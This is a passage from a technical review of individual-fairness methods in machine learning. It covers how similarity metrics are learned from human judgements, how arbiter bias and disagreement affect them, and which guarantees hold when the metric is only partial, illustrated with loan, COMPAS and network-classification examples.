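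A more informative experiment would score one trained model under several metrics that people have proposed for the task, such as a lender's weighting and a regulator's. It would report how many applicants get different nearest neighbours when the metric changes, and which pairs break the Lipschitz condition under one metric but not another. It would also cover several models, since a change of metric matters most when it alters which model looks fairest. Until such results exist for a given task, an auditor can at least publish the distance function, the feature scaling and the number of neighbours with the score, so that others can repeat the calculation with different choices.

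## Learning the metric from human judgements and from data

Several researchers have tried to collect people's judgements about whether two individuals should be treated alike and calculate the similarity metric that best fits them. They use these judgements because few people could say how many years at an address should count as much as £1,000 of income, but many more could look at two loan applicants and say whether a lender should treat them alike.

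### Three kinds of question

| Question | Answer | What the answer leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| How far apart are A and B, from 0 to 1? | A number | Nothing, if the judge is consistent |
| Are A and B comparable for this loan? | Yes or no | How close two people must be to count as comparable |
| Is A more like B or like C? | B or C | How large either distance is |

Numerical answers are the most informative but the hardest to give consistently. Ten applicants have 45 distances between them and form 120 groups of three, and the three distances within each group must satisfy the triangle inequality. Ilvento expects that staying consistent may take more effort as the number of questions grows.

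The third kind, a triplet question, is probably the easiest, because the judge needs neither a scale nor a cut-off. Ilvento notes that computer vision researchers have used triplet questions successfully. Wang, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data with Human Supervision*, cite earlier research that people find relative judgements easier than absolute ones. But they add that absolute judgements may be easier to obtain, since many organisations already have records of them. Neither paper compares the kinds of question on a fairness task, so the case for triplets comes from other fields.

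### Measuring distances from a few representatives

Ilvento's method relies on a human fairness arbiter, a fair-minded person who knows the field, answers honestly and has no explicit biases. The arbiter has to recognise similarity but doesn't have to explain it. Asking for every distance among 1,000 applicants would take 499,500 answers. Ilvento instead picks one applicant as a representative, $r$, and measures how far everyone else is from that person:

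1. The arbiter answers triplet questions such as "is $r$ more like A or like B?" A sorting algorithm uses the answers to list the applicants in order of distance from $r$.
2. The arbiter gives a number for the first and last applicants on the list.
3. If the two numbers differ by more than a tolerance $\alpha$, the method cuts the list in half and asks about the ends of each half. It continues until the two ends of every stretch are within $\alpha$ of each other.
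4. Everyone in a stretch gets the distance of its first member.
5. The estimated distance between any two applicants is the difference between their distances from $r$:

$$d_r(x, y) = |d(r, x) - d(r, y)|$$

Sorting the other 999 applicants takes about 9,000 triplet questions. With a tolerance of 0.05, the arbiter then has to give at most about 220 numbers instead of 999. At ten seconds each, the triplet questions alone would still take 25 hours.

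Apart from the rounding in step 4, the estimate never exceeds the true distance, because the triangle inequality, $d(r, x) \le d(r, y) + d(x, y)$, implies that $d(r, x) - d(r, y)$ is at most $d(x, y)$. Dwork and colleagues allow distances that break the triangle inequality, but Ilvento's guarantee doesn't hold for those distances.

Suppose the representative is 0.30 from A and 0.45 from B. A and B could then be 0.15 to 0.75 apart, and the method uses the smallest possible distance, 0.15. If the true distance is 0.75, the model loses some accuracy and may lower the stronger applicant's chance of a loan, but only an overestimate can weaken the fairness guarantee. If the method used 0.75 and the true distance were 0.15, the lender could give A a 20% chance of a loan and B a 95% chance, and an audit with the same metric would find nothing wrong. A lender has a reason to notice and challenge distances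 that are too small, but a rejected applicant is unlikely to find out that a distance was too large.

Using a single representative loses a lot of information. Two applicants each 0.30 from $r$ get an estimated distance of zero, although they may be 0.60 apart. Ilvento therefore repeats the procedure with several representatives and keeps the largest estimate for each pair, which is still no larger than the true distance. The estimate falls short of the true distance by at most twice the distance from either person to the nearest representative, so it is good if at least one of the two is close to a representative. Two unusual people far from all the representatives may appear much more alike than they are.

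Ilvento also calculates how many randomly chosen representatives are enough. In one illustration, 31% of people have at least 4% of the population within a distance of 0.1, and 95% certainty then requires 156 representatives. The guarantee covers only pairs that include at least one of the 31%, about half of all pairs, and their distances may still be underestimated by up to 0.6. With 1,000 applicants, this would take about 1.4 million triplet questions. Ilvento stresses that these results are meant to show that the approach is possible, not to give the best achievable performance, and suggests taking earlier representatives into account when choosing each new one.

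To cover people the arbiter has never seen, Ilvento trains classifiers on the arbiter's answers. Each classifier predicts whether a person is within a set distance of a particular representative, and together they give a rounded-down estimate of the person's actual distance from that representative. This works only if the recorded features contain enough information to predict the arbiter's judgements, which Ilvento assumes. A second version lets the arbiter declare a comparison "too close to call". This version needs fewer answers but gives less exact distances.

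The finished metric can place A closer to C than to B even when the arbiter says A is more like B. The Lipschitz condition allows this, but it would matter in Ilvento's example of a tax system that charged the richest and the poorest the same rate and the middle class a different one.

### Groups of comparable people and labelled pairs

In *Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data*, Mukherjee, Yurochkin and colleagues (2020) assume that people agree about fairness more often than they disagree, and try to capture that agreement. Their two methods, FACE and EXPLORE, both learn the weights of a Mahalanobis distance on an embedding $\varphi(x)$, a list of numbers that another model has already produced to represent a person or a word.

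FACE learns from groups whose members all deserve the same treatment. It assumes that each embedding is a sum of three parts:

$$\varphi_i = A u_i + B v_i + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $u_i$ stands for traits that should not count, such as gender, $v_i$ for traits that should, and $\varepsilon_i$ for random error. Members of a comparable group have nearly the same $v_i$, so subtracting the group's average from each member leaves mostly variation from $u_i$. FACE finds the few directions that account for most of this variation and gives them a weight of zero. The result is a projection like the one Yurochkin and colleagues built from sensitive directions.

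FACE goes wrong when the members of a group also differ in relevant ways. Let $s$ be the smallest variance along the directions FACE should remove, and $t$ the largest variance from everything else. The proven upper bound on the error includes the term $1/(s/t - 1)$, which doesn't shrink as the data grows. This term is 0.1 if $s$ is eleven times $t$, but 1 if $s$ is only twice $t$. Since the error can never exceed 1, the bound guarantees nothing in the second case.

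EXPLORE learns from pairs that someone has labelled comparable or not comparable. It assumes that the chance of the label "comparable" falls as the squared distance $d^2$ grows:

$$\Pr(\text{comparable}) = \frac{2}{1 + e^{d^2}}$$

In EXPLORE's model, the chance that a pair is labelled comparable falls from 1 at a squared distance of 0 to 0.54 at 1 and 0.09 at 3. EXPLORE chooses the weights that make the observed labels most likely. Mukherjee and colleagues recommend FACE when people can supply groups that really are comparable, since one large group carries more information than separate pairs. They recommend EXPLORE when the labels are noisy or people disagree.

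Mukherjee and colleagues tested both methods, FACE and EXPLORE, on word embeddings with ten standard tests of association. Three tests check for harmless associations, such as flowers with pleasant words, and both methods preserved all three. The other seven check for biases, such as associating European-American names with pleasant words more than African-American names. FACE learned from 1,200 baby names treated as one comparable group. EXPLORE learned from 50,000 pairs of names labelled comparable and 50,000 pairs of a positive and a negative word labelled not comparable. EXPLORE made five of the seven biases statistically undetectable. FACE also did this for five biases when it removed 50 directions, but for only four when it removed 3 and three when it removed 10. Neither method removed the association of mathematics with male words and the arts with female words, and the researchers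 suggest adding other gendered words to the training groups.

They also combined EXPLORE with the training method of Yurochkin and colleagues on the Adult income data. The new classifier gave the husband and wife versions of a record the same classification in 96.6% of cases, up from 93.4% with the earlier metric. Balanced accuracy rose from 78.9% to 79.4%.

In both experiments, the researchers decided what was comparable themselves, without labels from judges. In the first, they treated all names as comparable. In the second, they treated a man and a woman as comparable if both earned more than $50,000 or both earned less, and any two people as not comparable if one earned more and the other less. If discrimination has lowered women's salaries, the learned metric reflects that effect.

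### Learning from triplet answers

Olson and colleagues use only triplet questions and allow for mistakes in the answers. They assume that the judge has a Mahalanobis distance in mind, $d^2(x, y) = (x - y)^\top K (x - y)$, with an unknown weight matrix $K$. They also assume that $K$ has low rank, so only a few combinations of features matter. This is plausible for human judges. Ilvento argues that nobody can compare two college applications line by line, and that an arbiter more likely has a simple idea of a good student, such as someone talented and hardworking.

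The chance of each answer follows the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to analyse comparisons between two options. When the question is whether person $i$ is more like $j$ or like $k$,

$$\Pr(\text{the judge answers } k) = \frac{e^{d^2(i,j)}}{e^{d^2(i,j)} + e^{d^2(i,k)}}.$$

If $j$ and $k$ are equally far from $i$, the judge has a 50% chance of choosing either one. The further $j$ is from $i$ compared with $k$, the more likely the judge is to choose $k$.

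Take the three loan applicants again, with standardised features. A and B differ by 0.1 in income and 2 in years at an address, while A and C differ by 0.8 in income alone. Suppose a judge's squared distance gives income a weight of 1 and years a weight of 0.1. Then

$$d^2(A,B) = 0.1^2 + 0.1 \times 2^2 = 0.41, \qquad d^2(A,C) = 0.8^2 = 0.64,$$

and the chance that the judge finds A more like B is $e^{0.64}/(e^{0.41} + e^{0.64}) = 0.557$. If both features had a weight of 1, $d^2(A,B)$ would be 4.01 and the chance of that answer would be only 0.033. The answer "B" is therefore 17 times as likely under the first set of weights as under the second, so it is evidence that years should count for less.

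The algorithm looks for the weights that make all the answers together most likely. It writes $K$ as $WW^\top$, where $W$ has one column for each combination of features that matters, and minimises

$$\frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{t \in S} \log\left(1 + e^{-y_t \left(d^2(i,j) - d^2(i,k)\right)}\right).$$

$S$ is the set of triplets, and $y_t$ is 1 if the judge answered $k$ and −1 if the judge answered $j$. Gradient descent adjusts $W$ in small steps, each in the direction that lowers this sum fastest. The sum isn't convex in $W$, so a search from a random starting point could be slow or end in the wrong place. Olson and colleagues therefore calculate a starting point close to the answer:

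1. For each person $i$, the algorithm builds a random walk among the other people that tends to move towards those whom the judge finds less like $i$. The logarithm of the share of time the walk spends at person $j$ is roughly $d^2(i, j)$ plus a constant.
2. Subtracting row and column averages from the table of these estimates removes the constants.
3. An eigenvector calculation, the "spectral" part of the method, finds the $W$ that best reproduces the table from people's features.

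The starting calculation leaves out the 10% of people whose feature values are largest overall, because very long distances would upset the first step.

Olson and colleagues prove that after $T$ steps of gradient descent with data on $n$ people, the estimate $\hat{K}$ satisfies

$$\|\hat{K} - K\| \le c \, (e^{-T} + 1/n)$$

with high probability, for some constant $c$. The first term soon becomes negligible, and the second shrinks as the number of people grows. The proof assumes that:

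- the judge really uses a Mahalanobis distance of low rank and answers as the Bradley-Terry model describes;
- the people are independent draws from one population in which extreme feature values are very rare;
- squared distances from one person to two others usually differ by a reasonable amount;
- the judge answers a fixed share of all possible triplets, however many people there are;
- the number of features stays fixed or grows very slowly, so that its fourth power is small compared with $n$.

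Meeting the assumption about the share of triplets takes a lot of work. In the experiments with artificial data, 120 people with 20 features each give 1,685,040 possible triplets, and the algorithm received answers to about half of them. At ten seconds per answer, that would be more than 2,300 hours of work. The fourth power of 20 is 160,000, far more than 120, so the theorem has little bearing on these runs. They are separate evidence that the algorithm can work outside the proof's conditions.

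Triplet answers show only which of two distances is larger, so the model infers the size of the distances from how consistently the judge answers. It infers larger distances for a judge who nearly always gives the same answer than for one who hesitates. The resulting scale doesn't determine how many percentage points of difference in treatment would be fair. Someone still has to set the constant $L$ in the Lipschitz condition, or ask the judge for a few numerical distances, as Ilvento does.

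### Fairness under the estimated and the true metric

Olson and colleagues simulated the answers to these triplet questions instead of asking people. For each dataset, they generated a random $K$ of rank 3, treated it as the true metric and drew the answers from the Bradley-Terry model. After 200 steps, the estimates were close to the true metric in all the main experiments. The researchers then trained a neural network to be accurate and individually fair under the estimated metric, and measured its fairness under both metrics.

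Their fairness score takes each person's record and looks for a nearby record, under the chosen metric, on which the network makes a larger error. It divides the second error by the first and averages the results. A score close to 1 means that small changes to a record hardly affect how well the network does, and a score well above 1 is a sign of unfairness. The results on real data were:

| Dataset | Score under the estimated metric | Score under the true metric | Difference |
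|---|---|---|---|
| Employment (US census survey) | 0.9999 | 0.9980 | 0.19% |
| Moving house (US census survey) | 0.9998 | 0.9997 | 0.01% |
| Credit card default (Taiwan) | 0.9982 | 1.0028 | 0.46% |
| Diabetes (US health survey) | 1.0009 | 0.9995 | 0.14% |
| Violent crime in US communities | 1.1096 | 1.1829 | 6.20% |

On nine artificial datasets, the score differed by only 0.19% to 0.60% between the estimated and true metrics. The crime data is the exception and may be the most informative case, because the score on the other datasets was close to 1 under both metrics, which left little unfairness to measure. The crime network was clearly less fair, and the estimated metric underestimated its unfairness. Its score exceeded 1 by 0.11 under the estimated metric and by 0.18 under the true one. The largest Lipschitz ratio was far less stable than the score, differing by as much as 160% between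 the two metrics.

Olson and colleagues don't report scores for a network trained with ordinary Euclidean distance or with no fairness requirement, so we can't tell how much of the fairness came from learning the right metric. The experiments show that the algorithm can recover a metric from answers that fit its assumptions, but not whether people's answers fit them.

### What happened when researchers asked people

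Wang and colleagues collected people's judgements about COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend and helps American judges decide on bail. They recruited 29 people in the United States who said they had served on a jury, and excluded nine who failed attention checks or finished too quickly. The remaining 20 each assessed the same 200 defendants from Florida, which took 71 minutes on average.

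The participants saw each defendant's demographic details and criminal history. They rated how likely the defendant was to commit another crime within two years, on a five-point scale, then said whether they would grant bail and how confident they were. Wang and colleagues inferred similarity from the ratings rather than asking about it directly, treating two defendants as similar if a participant gave them the same or nearly the same risk rating. They paid a bonus for each bail decision that matched what the defendant went on to do, so participants had a financial reason to predict accurately. The learned metric therefore describes perceived risk more than participants' views on who deserves equal treatment.

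Participants who rated the risk the same often made different bail decisions. On average, they granted bail to 43.1% of the defendants they considered likely to reoffend, but individual rates ranged from 0% to 95.6%. For defendants they considered extremely likely to reoffend, the average was 18.9% and the range was 0% to 76.5%. The paper doesn't report how often two participants rated the same defendant alike, so we don't know how much they agreed about the risk itself.

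Wang and colleagues then compared three ways of learning a Mahalanobis distance from the ratings. One uses each defendant's nearest neighbours, one uses similar and dissimilar pairs, and one uses triplets constructed from the ratings. They trained each on 140 defendants and tested it on the other 60, and repeated this ten times. All three predicted a defendant's rating from the five nearest neighbours about equally well, and only slightly better than Euclidean distance did, which surprised the researchers. The learned metrics had a larger advantage over Euclidean distance in putting triplets in the right order, and the three methods also differed from one another on this test.

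In a further test, Wang and colleagues used COMPAS's own risk scores instead of the participants' ratings. Euclidean distance put between 31% and 40% of triplets in the wrong order, depending on how large a difference in score the triplets involved. Guessing would get half wrong. The better of two learned metrics got between 29% and 38% wrong. The improvement over Euclidean distance is only 2 to 5 percentage points, about the same as the variation they report for each figure, although they call it a large margin.

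### Constraints without a metric

Jung, Kearns and colleagues (2019), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation*, use people's judgements directly, without building a metric. They show a stakeholder two people, A and B, and offer four answers: the model must treat them the same, it must treat A at least as well as B, it must treat B at least as well as A, or it may treat them differently without any constraint. The second and third answers constrain the model in only one direction, which the Lipschitz condition cannot do because a distance is the same in both directions. But stakeholders cannot specify how large a difference is acceptable. Their answers don't have to be consistent with one another, so a panel can include people who disagree.

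Meeting every demand exactly is usually impossible without making the model useless, so Jung and colleagues allow two kinds of slack. Suppose some stakeholders say that the model should treat person $j$ at least as well as person $i$, and let $w_{ij}$ be their share of the panel. The model must then satisfy

$$f(x_i) - f(x_j) \le \gamma + \alpha_{ij}, \qquad \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i,j} w_{ij} \, \alpha_{ij} \le \eta.$$

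The constant $\gamma$ is the difference the model is allowed for any pair. Any excess, $\alpha_{ij}$, counts against a shared budget $\eta$, and $m$ is the number of ordered pairs the researchers asked about.

The loan model gives A, B and C chances of 0.30, 0.70 and 0.35. Suppose 60% of a panel says that A should do at least as well as B, 20% says that C should do at least as well as B, and nobody asks for any other constraint. With $\gamma = 0.10$, the excesses are 0.30 and 0.25. Three people form six ordered pairs, so the total is $(0.6 \times 0.30 + 0.2 \times 0.25)/6 = 0.038$. The model passes with a budget of 0.04 and fails with 0.03.

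To find the most accurate classifier within these limits, Jung and colleagues set up a repeated game in which one player proposes a classifier and the other raises the penalties on the constraints it breaks. The average of the proposed classifiers approaches the best solution. They also prove that the average violation in a sample with enough people and pairs is close to the average in the population.

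Jung and colleagues tried the method with 43 undergraduates and the COMPAS data. Each student saw 50 random pairs of defendants and answered the simpler question of whether the model should treat the two equally. The students asked for equal treatment in 1,432 of the 2,150 pairs, about two thirds. The researchers then trained a separate model for each student to respect that student's answers.

Meeting the students' demands reduced accuracy by very different amounts. Without any constraints, the model was wrong about 32% of defendants. For some students, it could become much fairer with little extra error. It could satisfy others only by making its predictions more random, which raised the error to as much as 50%. The error was generally higher for students who asked for more constraints, but even among students with about 16 constraints each, it varied by nearly 8 percentage points.

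When Jung and colleagues pooled all 1,432 constraints, the most accurate model violated the average constraint by only about 25%. They take this to mean that about a quarter of the constraints cause all the conflict with accuracy. The students had no personal stake in the COMPAS predictions, and the researchers warn against basing policy on the students' answers. The researchers also measured these results on the training data.

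### Judges who pass on their biases

Fleisher considers human arbiters one of the most promising sources of a metric, and compares using them to the way moral philosophers test theories against intuitions about particular cases. People who can recognise similarity without being able to explain it may still have prejudices they are unaware of. Fleisher argues that research on implicit bias undermines a common defence of the method, which is that errors cancel out when enough people answer. Averaging many answers reduces random errors, but it doesn't remove errors that most judges share.

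Suppose two applicants of different races are equally qualified, so their true distance is 0. Each judge makes a random error with a standard deviation of 0.10, and all the judges unknowingly add 0.15 because of race. Averaging over 100 judges reduces the random error to about 0.01, but the average distance is still about 0.15, and adding more judges would not correct it. The lender is then allowed to give the two applicants chances that differ by up to 15 percentage points. Overstating distances is the harmful kind of error, and here it affects exactly the pairs that a fair metric should protect.

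One reply is to choose the judges carefully. Ilvento's arbiter has no explicit biases but may have implicit ones. Ilvento asks whether arbiters should pass a bias test and whether historically disadvantaged groups should choose some of them, and leaves both questions to public debate. Arbiters chosen this way might at least not all share the same bias. Ilvento also suggests learning a separate metric from each arbiter, so that an institution can later remove one arbiter's judgements without starting again.

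Another reply is to audit the judgements. Fleisher knew of no work on learned metrics that explicitly considered implicit bias, but Ilvento's 2019 paper sketches a check for it. An arbiter first says whether a sensitive attribute, such as race, should affect a particular answer. If the arbiter says no, other arbiters answer the same question with that attribute removed or changed. A different answer suggests that the attribute influenced the first arbiter. Ilvento doesn't consider this a complete solution, because it is probably impossible to remove every trace of race or gender from a record. The check also doesn't apply when an arbiter says that race should count, as a supporter of affirmative action might.

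Fleisher advises using a learned metric together with comparisons between groups. If a lender used the extra 15 points against applicants of one race, the gap would be hard to see in any single pair but might be obvious in the approval rates. Group comparisons have their own flaws, but they don't depend on the same judgements as the metric.

### When judges disagree

Even unbiased judges may disagree, and Ilvento would worry about a system whose arbiters never did. Judges may disagree because they know different things about the applicants, because one of them has made a mistake, or because society has no settled view. Only the first two are errors that better information could correct.

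Every way of combining the judges' answers gives some judges more influence than others. Suppose one judge puts two applicants 0.05 apart and another puts them 0.40 apart. If the system uses the smaller distance for every pair, a model that passes is fair by both judges' standards, but a single judge can require equal treatment even when all the others disagree. If the system uses the larger distance, a single judge can permit unequal treatment. Ilvento proposes using the smaller distance for minor disagreements and discussing major ones, in the hope that people will agree more easily about a specific pair of applicants than about a general principle.

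Pooling triplet answers in a Bradley-Terry model hides disagreement between judges. If 60% of judges find A more like B and 40% find A more like C, the two fitted squared distances differ by $\ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41$. The difference would be the same if every judge were unsure and leaned slightly towards B. In the first case, 40% of the judges may have a firm and reasonable objection that the learned metric does not record. The weights $w_{ij}$ of Jung and colleagues reflect how many judges hold each view, but ignoring a small minority's demands still carries little penalty.

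If the arbiters' disagreement reflects a real lack of consensus, Ilvento suggests that a fair procedure may be a better aim than a metric. The arbiters may also agree, but no algorithm can reproduce their judgements from the recorded features. In that case, Ilvento argues that replacing human decisions with automated ones is a privilege, not a right, and that the decision may always need human oversight.

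## Fairness guarantees with a partial or uncertain metric

Learning a whole metric takes many judgements, and the result can still be wrong. Olson and colleagues say that the lack of a metric has kept individual fairness from wide use, even in fields such as personalised medicine. Other researchers have therefore looked for ways to guarantee fairness with a partial or uncertain metric.

| Approach | What people must supply | What it offers |
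|---|---|---|
| Metric multifairness | Distances for a random sample of pairs, and a list of sets of pairs | The fairness condition holds on average within each set |
| Learning from an auditor | Reports of pairs that the model treats too differently | Violations become rare over time |
| FairExpand | Similarities for a few dozen pairs | Better graph scores in experiments, with no guarantee |
| Soul-A | Similarities that may be slightly wrong | Predictions that change less when the similarities change, with no guarantee |

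### Fairness on average over many sets of pairs

In *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness*, Kim, Reingold and Rothblum apply the Lipschitz condition to averages. Someone first draws up a collection of sets of pairs, such as all pairs with one applicant from each of two districts. A model satisfies metric multifairness if, for every set $S$ in the collection,

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \in S}\,|f(x) - f(y)| \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \in S}\,[d(x,y)] + \tau.$$

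Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the pairs in $S$, and $\tau$ is a small allowance for error. If each pair were its own set, this would be the ordinary condition with the same allowance.

An average is much easier to estimate than every distance. A panel of experts gives distances for randomly chosen pairs, and their answers may contain errors as long as they are right on average. Ignoring constants and minor factors, the method needs $\log|\mathcal{C}| / (\gamma\tau^2)$ distances, where $|\mathcal{C}|$ is the number of sets and $\gamma$ is the share of all pairs that the smallest set contains. Going from a thousand sets to a million only doubles this number, but halving $\tau$ quadruples it. The method doesn't need to learn the metric itself, so the metric can be arbitrarily complex.

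The algorithm checks the sets at every training step. If the model clearly breaks the condition for one of them, the next step reduces that violation. Otherwise, the next step improves accuracy. The same procedure can correct a finished model's predictions without its training data. Kim and colleagues suggest this for advertising platforms that can't rely on advertisers to be fair. The guarantee then covers only the people whose predictions the platform corrected.

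The protection depends on which sets of pairs the collection contains. Suppose 80% of group P and 50% of group Q are creditworthy. The metric puts a creditworthy applicant 0.6 away from one who isn't, and puts any two applicants of the same kind at distance zero. A random member of P and a random member of Q differ in creditworthiness half the time, so their average distance is 0.30. If the collection contains only the set of pairs with one applicant from P and one from Q, a lender can give everyone in P a 0.7 chance of a loan and everyone in Q a 0.4 chance. A creditworthy applicant from Q then does worse than an applicant from P who isn't creditworthy. Adding the set of pairs in which both applicants are creditworthy would rule this out, because the average distance in that set is zero.

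Kim and colleagues therefore recommend a very large collection, such as every set that a short decision tree can pick out. If the pairs in one of these sets are close together, most of them get nearly the original protection. With an average distance of 0.01 and $\tau = 0.01$, the average difference in treatment is at most 0.02, so treatment can differ by more than 0.20 in at most 10% of the pairs.

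The guarantee can still allow unfair treatment of a single person. Suppose there are 100 creditworthy applicants from each group, making 10,000 cross-group pairs, all at distance zero. The lender gives 199 of the applicants a 0.9 chance of a loan and refuses one woman from Q. She appears in 100 pairs, each with a difference of 0.9. The average difference over all pairs is therefore 0.009, and the lender passes with $\tau = 0.01$. A set containing only her pairs would reveal the refusal, but the sets have to be large, and in a population of 10,000 the pairs that include any one person make up 0.02% of the total.

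Kim and colleagues prove that any method with this guarantee needs a number of distances that grows with $\log|\mathcal{C}|$, unless its predictions are nearly useless. A small sample therefore can't protect every large set at once. Checking a huge collection one set at a time is also slow. Faster methods exist for collections with a simple enough structure, but under a standard assumption from cryptography, no fast method works for all collections. The paper contains no experiments.

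The guarantee still depends on the metric, since the experts' distances come from it. Any bias that all the experts share carries over to the averages. Whoever chooses the collection also decides which groups of people the guarantee can protect.

### Learning from an auditor's complaints

People who can't put a number on similarity may still recognise unfair treatment when they see it. Gillen and colleagues built a learning method on this idea in 2018. It needed an auditor who reported every violation and whose sense of similarity followed a Mahalanobis distance. Bechavod, Jung and Wu (2020), in *Metric-Free Individual Fairness in Online Learning*, dropped both requirements. Their auditor can have any idea of distance that is never negative and is the same in both directions, and it may even change from day to day. Each round goes as follows:

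1. The lender chooses a policy, and $k$ applicants arrive.
2. The policy gives each applicant a chance of approval.
3. The auditor looks for two applicants whose chances differ by more than their distance plus a tolerance, and reports one such pair if any exist.
4. The lender learns who would have repaid and updates the policy.

The update turns complaints into ordinary training data. Suppose the auditor objects to predictions of 0.30 for applicant A and 0.70 for applicant B. The lender adds $C$ invented copies of A, labelled as having repaid, and $C$ of B, labelled as having defaulted. Any standard learning algorithm will move the two predictions closer together. The value of $C$ determines how much a complaint counts relative to a wrong prediction.

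A lender that refuses everyone never hears a complaint, so the guarantee has to cover accuracy too. It does so through regret, which is the number of errors the lender makes beyond those of the best fixed policy that would have been fair in every round. After $T$ rounds, Bechavod and colleagues bound both the regret and the number of rounds with a violation by

$$(C + k)\sqrt{T \ln|\mathcal{H}|}, \qquad C \ge \frac{k+1}{\epsilon}.$$

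Here $|\mathcal{H}|$ is the number of basic decision rules that a policy can mix, and $\epsilon$ is extra slack in what counts as a violation. Since $\sqrt{T}$ grows more slowly than $T$, the share of rounds with a violation shrinks towards zero.

That can take a long time. With 10 applicants per round, a slack of 0.1 and 1,000 basic rules, $C$ is 110 and the bound is about $315\sqrt{T}$. This is more than $T$ until round 99,500, so the bound guarantees nothing for about the first million applicants. Actual performance may be much better, but the paper doesn't include experiments.

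A correction in 2022 also weakened the result. The lender may change its policy every round, so it can make fewer errors than the best fixed policy. This can offset the penalties for complaints, so the lender can score well overall while continuing to treat people unfairly. The violation bound therefore needs the extra assumption that the lender doesn't beat every fair policy on accuracy in the rounds without complaints. Bechavod and colleagues find this plausible when the applicants in different rounds are much alike.

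*Monotone Individual Fairness* (Bechavod, 2024) avoids the assumption by raising the penalty after complaints and slowly lowering it when there are none. The table compares how the bounds grow, with constants omitted and $T$ set to one million.

| Version | Regret | Rounds with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| 2020, with the extra assumption | $T^{1/2}$ = 1,000 | $T^{1/2}$ = 1,000 |
| 2020, with a higher fixed penalty | $T^{7/9}$ = 46,400 | $T^{7/9}$ = 46,400 |
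| 2024 | $T^{1/2}$ = 1,000 | $T^{3/4}$ = 31,600 |
| 2024, when the lender sees outcomes only for approved applicants | $T^{2/3}$ = 10,000 | $T^{5/6}$ = 100,000 |

The last row is closest to real lending, because a bank never finds out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

The guarantee has substantial limits. It covers only pairs of people who apply in the same round, so a lender can treat two identical applicants differently if one applies on Monday and the other on Tuesday. The auditor reports violations only after the decision, when the applicants have already been treated unfairly. The bounds also assume that the auditor never misses a round with a violation, which requires checking 45 pairs in a round of 10 applicants and 4,950 in a round of 100.

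The auditor still uses a distance, even though the 2020 paper's title calls the method "metric-free", and a different auditor would teach the lender a different policy. Low regret is also a weaker guarantee when the auditor is strict. If only a nearly constant policy would have satisfied the auditor in every round, the lender needs very little accuracy to match it.

### Panels of auditors and fairness under several metrics

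Bechavod also allows a panel of auditors, with any voting rule under which an additional objection can never clear the lender. For each pair of applicants, the panel then behaves exactly like a single auditor. Suppose five auditors put two applicants 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40 apart, and the applicants' chances of a loan differ by 0.25. The first three auditors object. As the difference grows, the auditors start objecting in the same order, so under majority rule the panel objects once the difference passes 0.20, the third auditor's limit. If a single objection is enough, the panel's limit is 0.05, and if the panel must be unanimous, it is 0.40. The decisive auditor can differ between pairs.

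Auditors have to do more under majority voting than a single auditor would, because each must list every objection. If three auditors each report a different pair, the panel may overlook a pair to which all three object.

If one auditor's objection is enough, decisions must be fair under every auditor's metric at once. This is like using the smallest of several judges' distances for each pair. It might appeal to a regulator who can't choose between several plausible metrics.

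However, the combined requirement can be stricter than any single metric. Suppose A and B differ only in postcode, and B and C differ only in how long they have had their jobs. One metric ignores postcode and puts C 0.3 away from A and B. A second metric ignores time in the job and puts A 0.3 away from B and C. The first requires the same treatment for A and B, and the second requires it for B and C. A and C must therefore get the same treatment too, although each metric alone would let their chances differ by 0.3.

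Longer chains work the same way. If every recorded feature is irrelevant under at least one metric in the set, and all combinations of features occur, only a model that treats everyone the same can be fair under every metric. Requiring fairness under a set of metrics is therefore practical only when the metrics largely agree on which features are relevant. If they disagree, someone has to decide which metrics belong in the set, which is the original problem of choosing a metric.

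### Spreading a few known similarities through a network

FairExpand, the method of Salganik and colleagues, starts with similarities for only 20 to 50 pairs in a network. It then repeats two phases 15 times:

1. It trains a model to classify the network's members, with the graph score on the known pairs as a penalty.
2. It uses the model's output to guess which other pairs are similar, and adds ten new links to the similarity graph. Eight are the most probable ones, and two are random.

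Guessing links is difficult because a missing link can mean either that two members are dissimilar or that nobody has compared them, so FairExpand treats missing links as unknown. It also adds random links because, with so few known pairs, the guessed links almost always join members who are already linked.

Salganik and colleagues tested FairExpand on four citation networks, a network of Amazon purchases and the social network Flickr. In the table, the number before the slash is the F1 score, an accuracy measure where 1 is perfect, and the number after it is the graph score, where lower is fairer.

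| Network | Ordinary model | First phase only | FairExpand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coauthor | 0.92 / 32,624 | 0.88 / 8,021 | 0.78 / 2,780 |
| Amazon | 0.93 / 62,277 | 0.85 / 8,982 | 0.81 / 5,712 |
| Flickr | 0.51 / 10,506 | 0.38 / 906 | 0.42 / 41 |
| Pubmed | 0.87 / 2,094 | 0.86 / 1,526 | 0.86 / 1,425 |
| Cora | 0.86 / 360 | 0.85 / 239 | 0.85 / 261 |
| Citeseer | 0.76 / 111 | 0.75 / 126 | 0.76 / 77 |

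The graph score fell by more than 90% on the first three networks, but accuracy also fell by 0.09 to 0.14. On the other three, accuracy hardly changed and the graph score fell by about 30%.

The paper weighs accuracy against the graph score using a balance score, which is 0.7 times the share of accuracy the model keeps plus 0.3 times the share of the graph score it removes. FairExpand has the best published balance score on five of the six networks. But when the formula is applied to the averages in the table, the first phase alone scores higher than FairExpand on Coauthor (0.90 against 0.87), Amazon (0.90 against 0.88) and Cora (0.79 against 0.77). Differences between runs could explain small discrepancies, but the published score for the first phase on Amazon is 0.69, far below the recalculated 0.90. The case for the second phase is therefore weaker than the paper suggests.

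It is also doubtful that the second phase works by finding similar members. On Coauthor, the graph score was 5,141 when all the new links were the most probable ones, and 2,780 when a fifth of them were random. A random link there has about a 1 in 7,700 chance of joining two members who are similar by the paper's own threshold. Links between dissimilar members push the model to treat everyone more alike, which lowers the graph score whether or not the right members move closer together. For example, halving every difference in output cuts the score to a quarter.

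The links also cover only a small part of the network. The 50 starting pairs on Coauthor involve at most 100 members, and these make up 57% of the members in the final similarity graph. That graph therefore covers at most about 175 of the network's 18,333 members.

Salganik and colleagues didn't use an expert in these experiments. They calculated the cosine similarity of the members' features, gave the model a few of the similar pairs and used the rest to score it. The model's input included the same features, which might have made the task too easy, so they repeated the test, calculating the similarities from half of the features and giving the model the other half. The graph score still fell on all six networks, by 9% on Citeseer and by 35% to 93% on the others.

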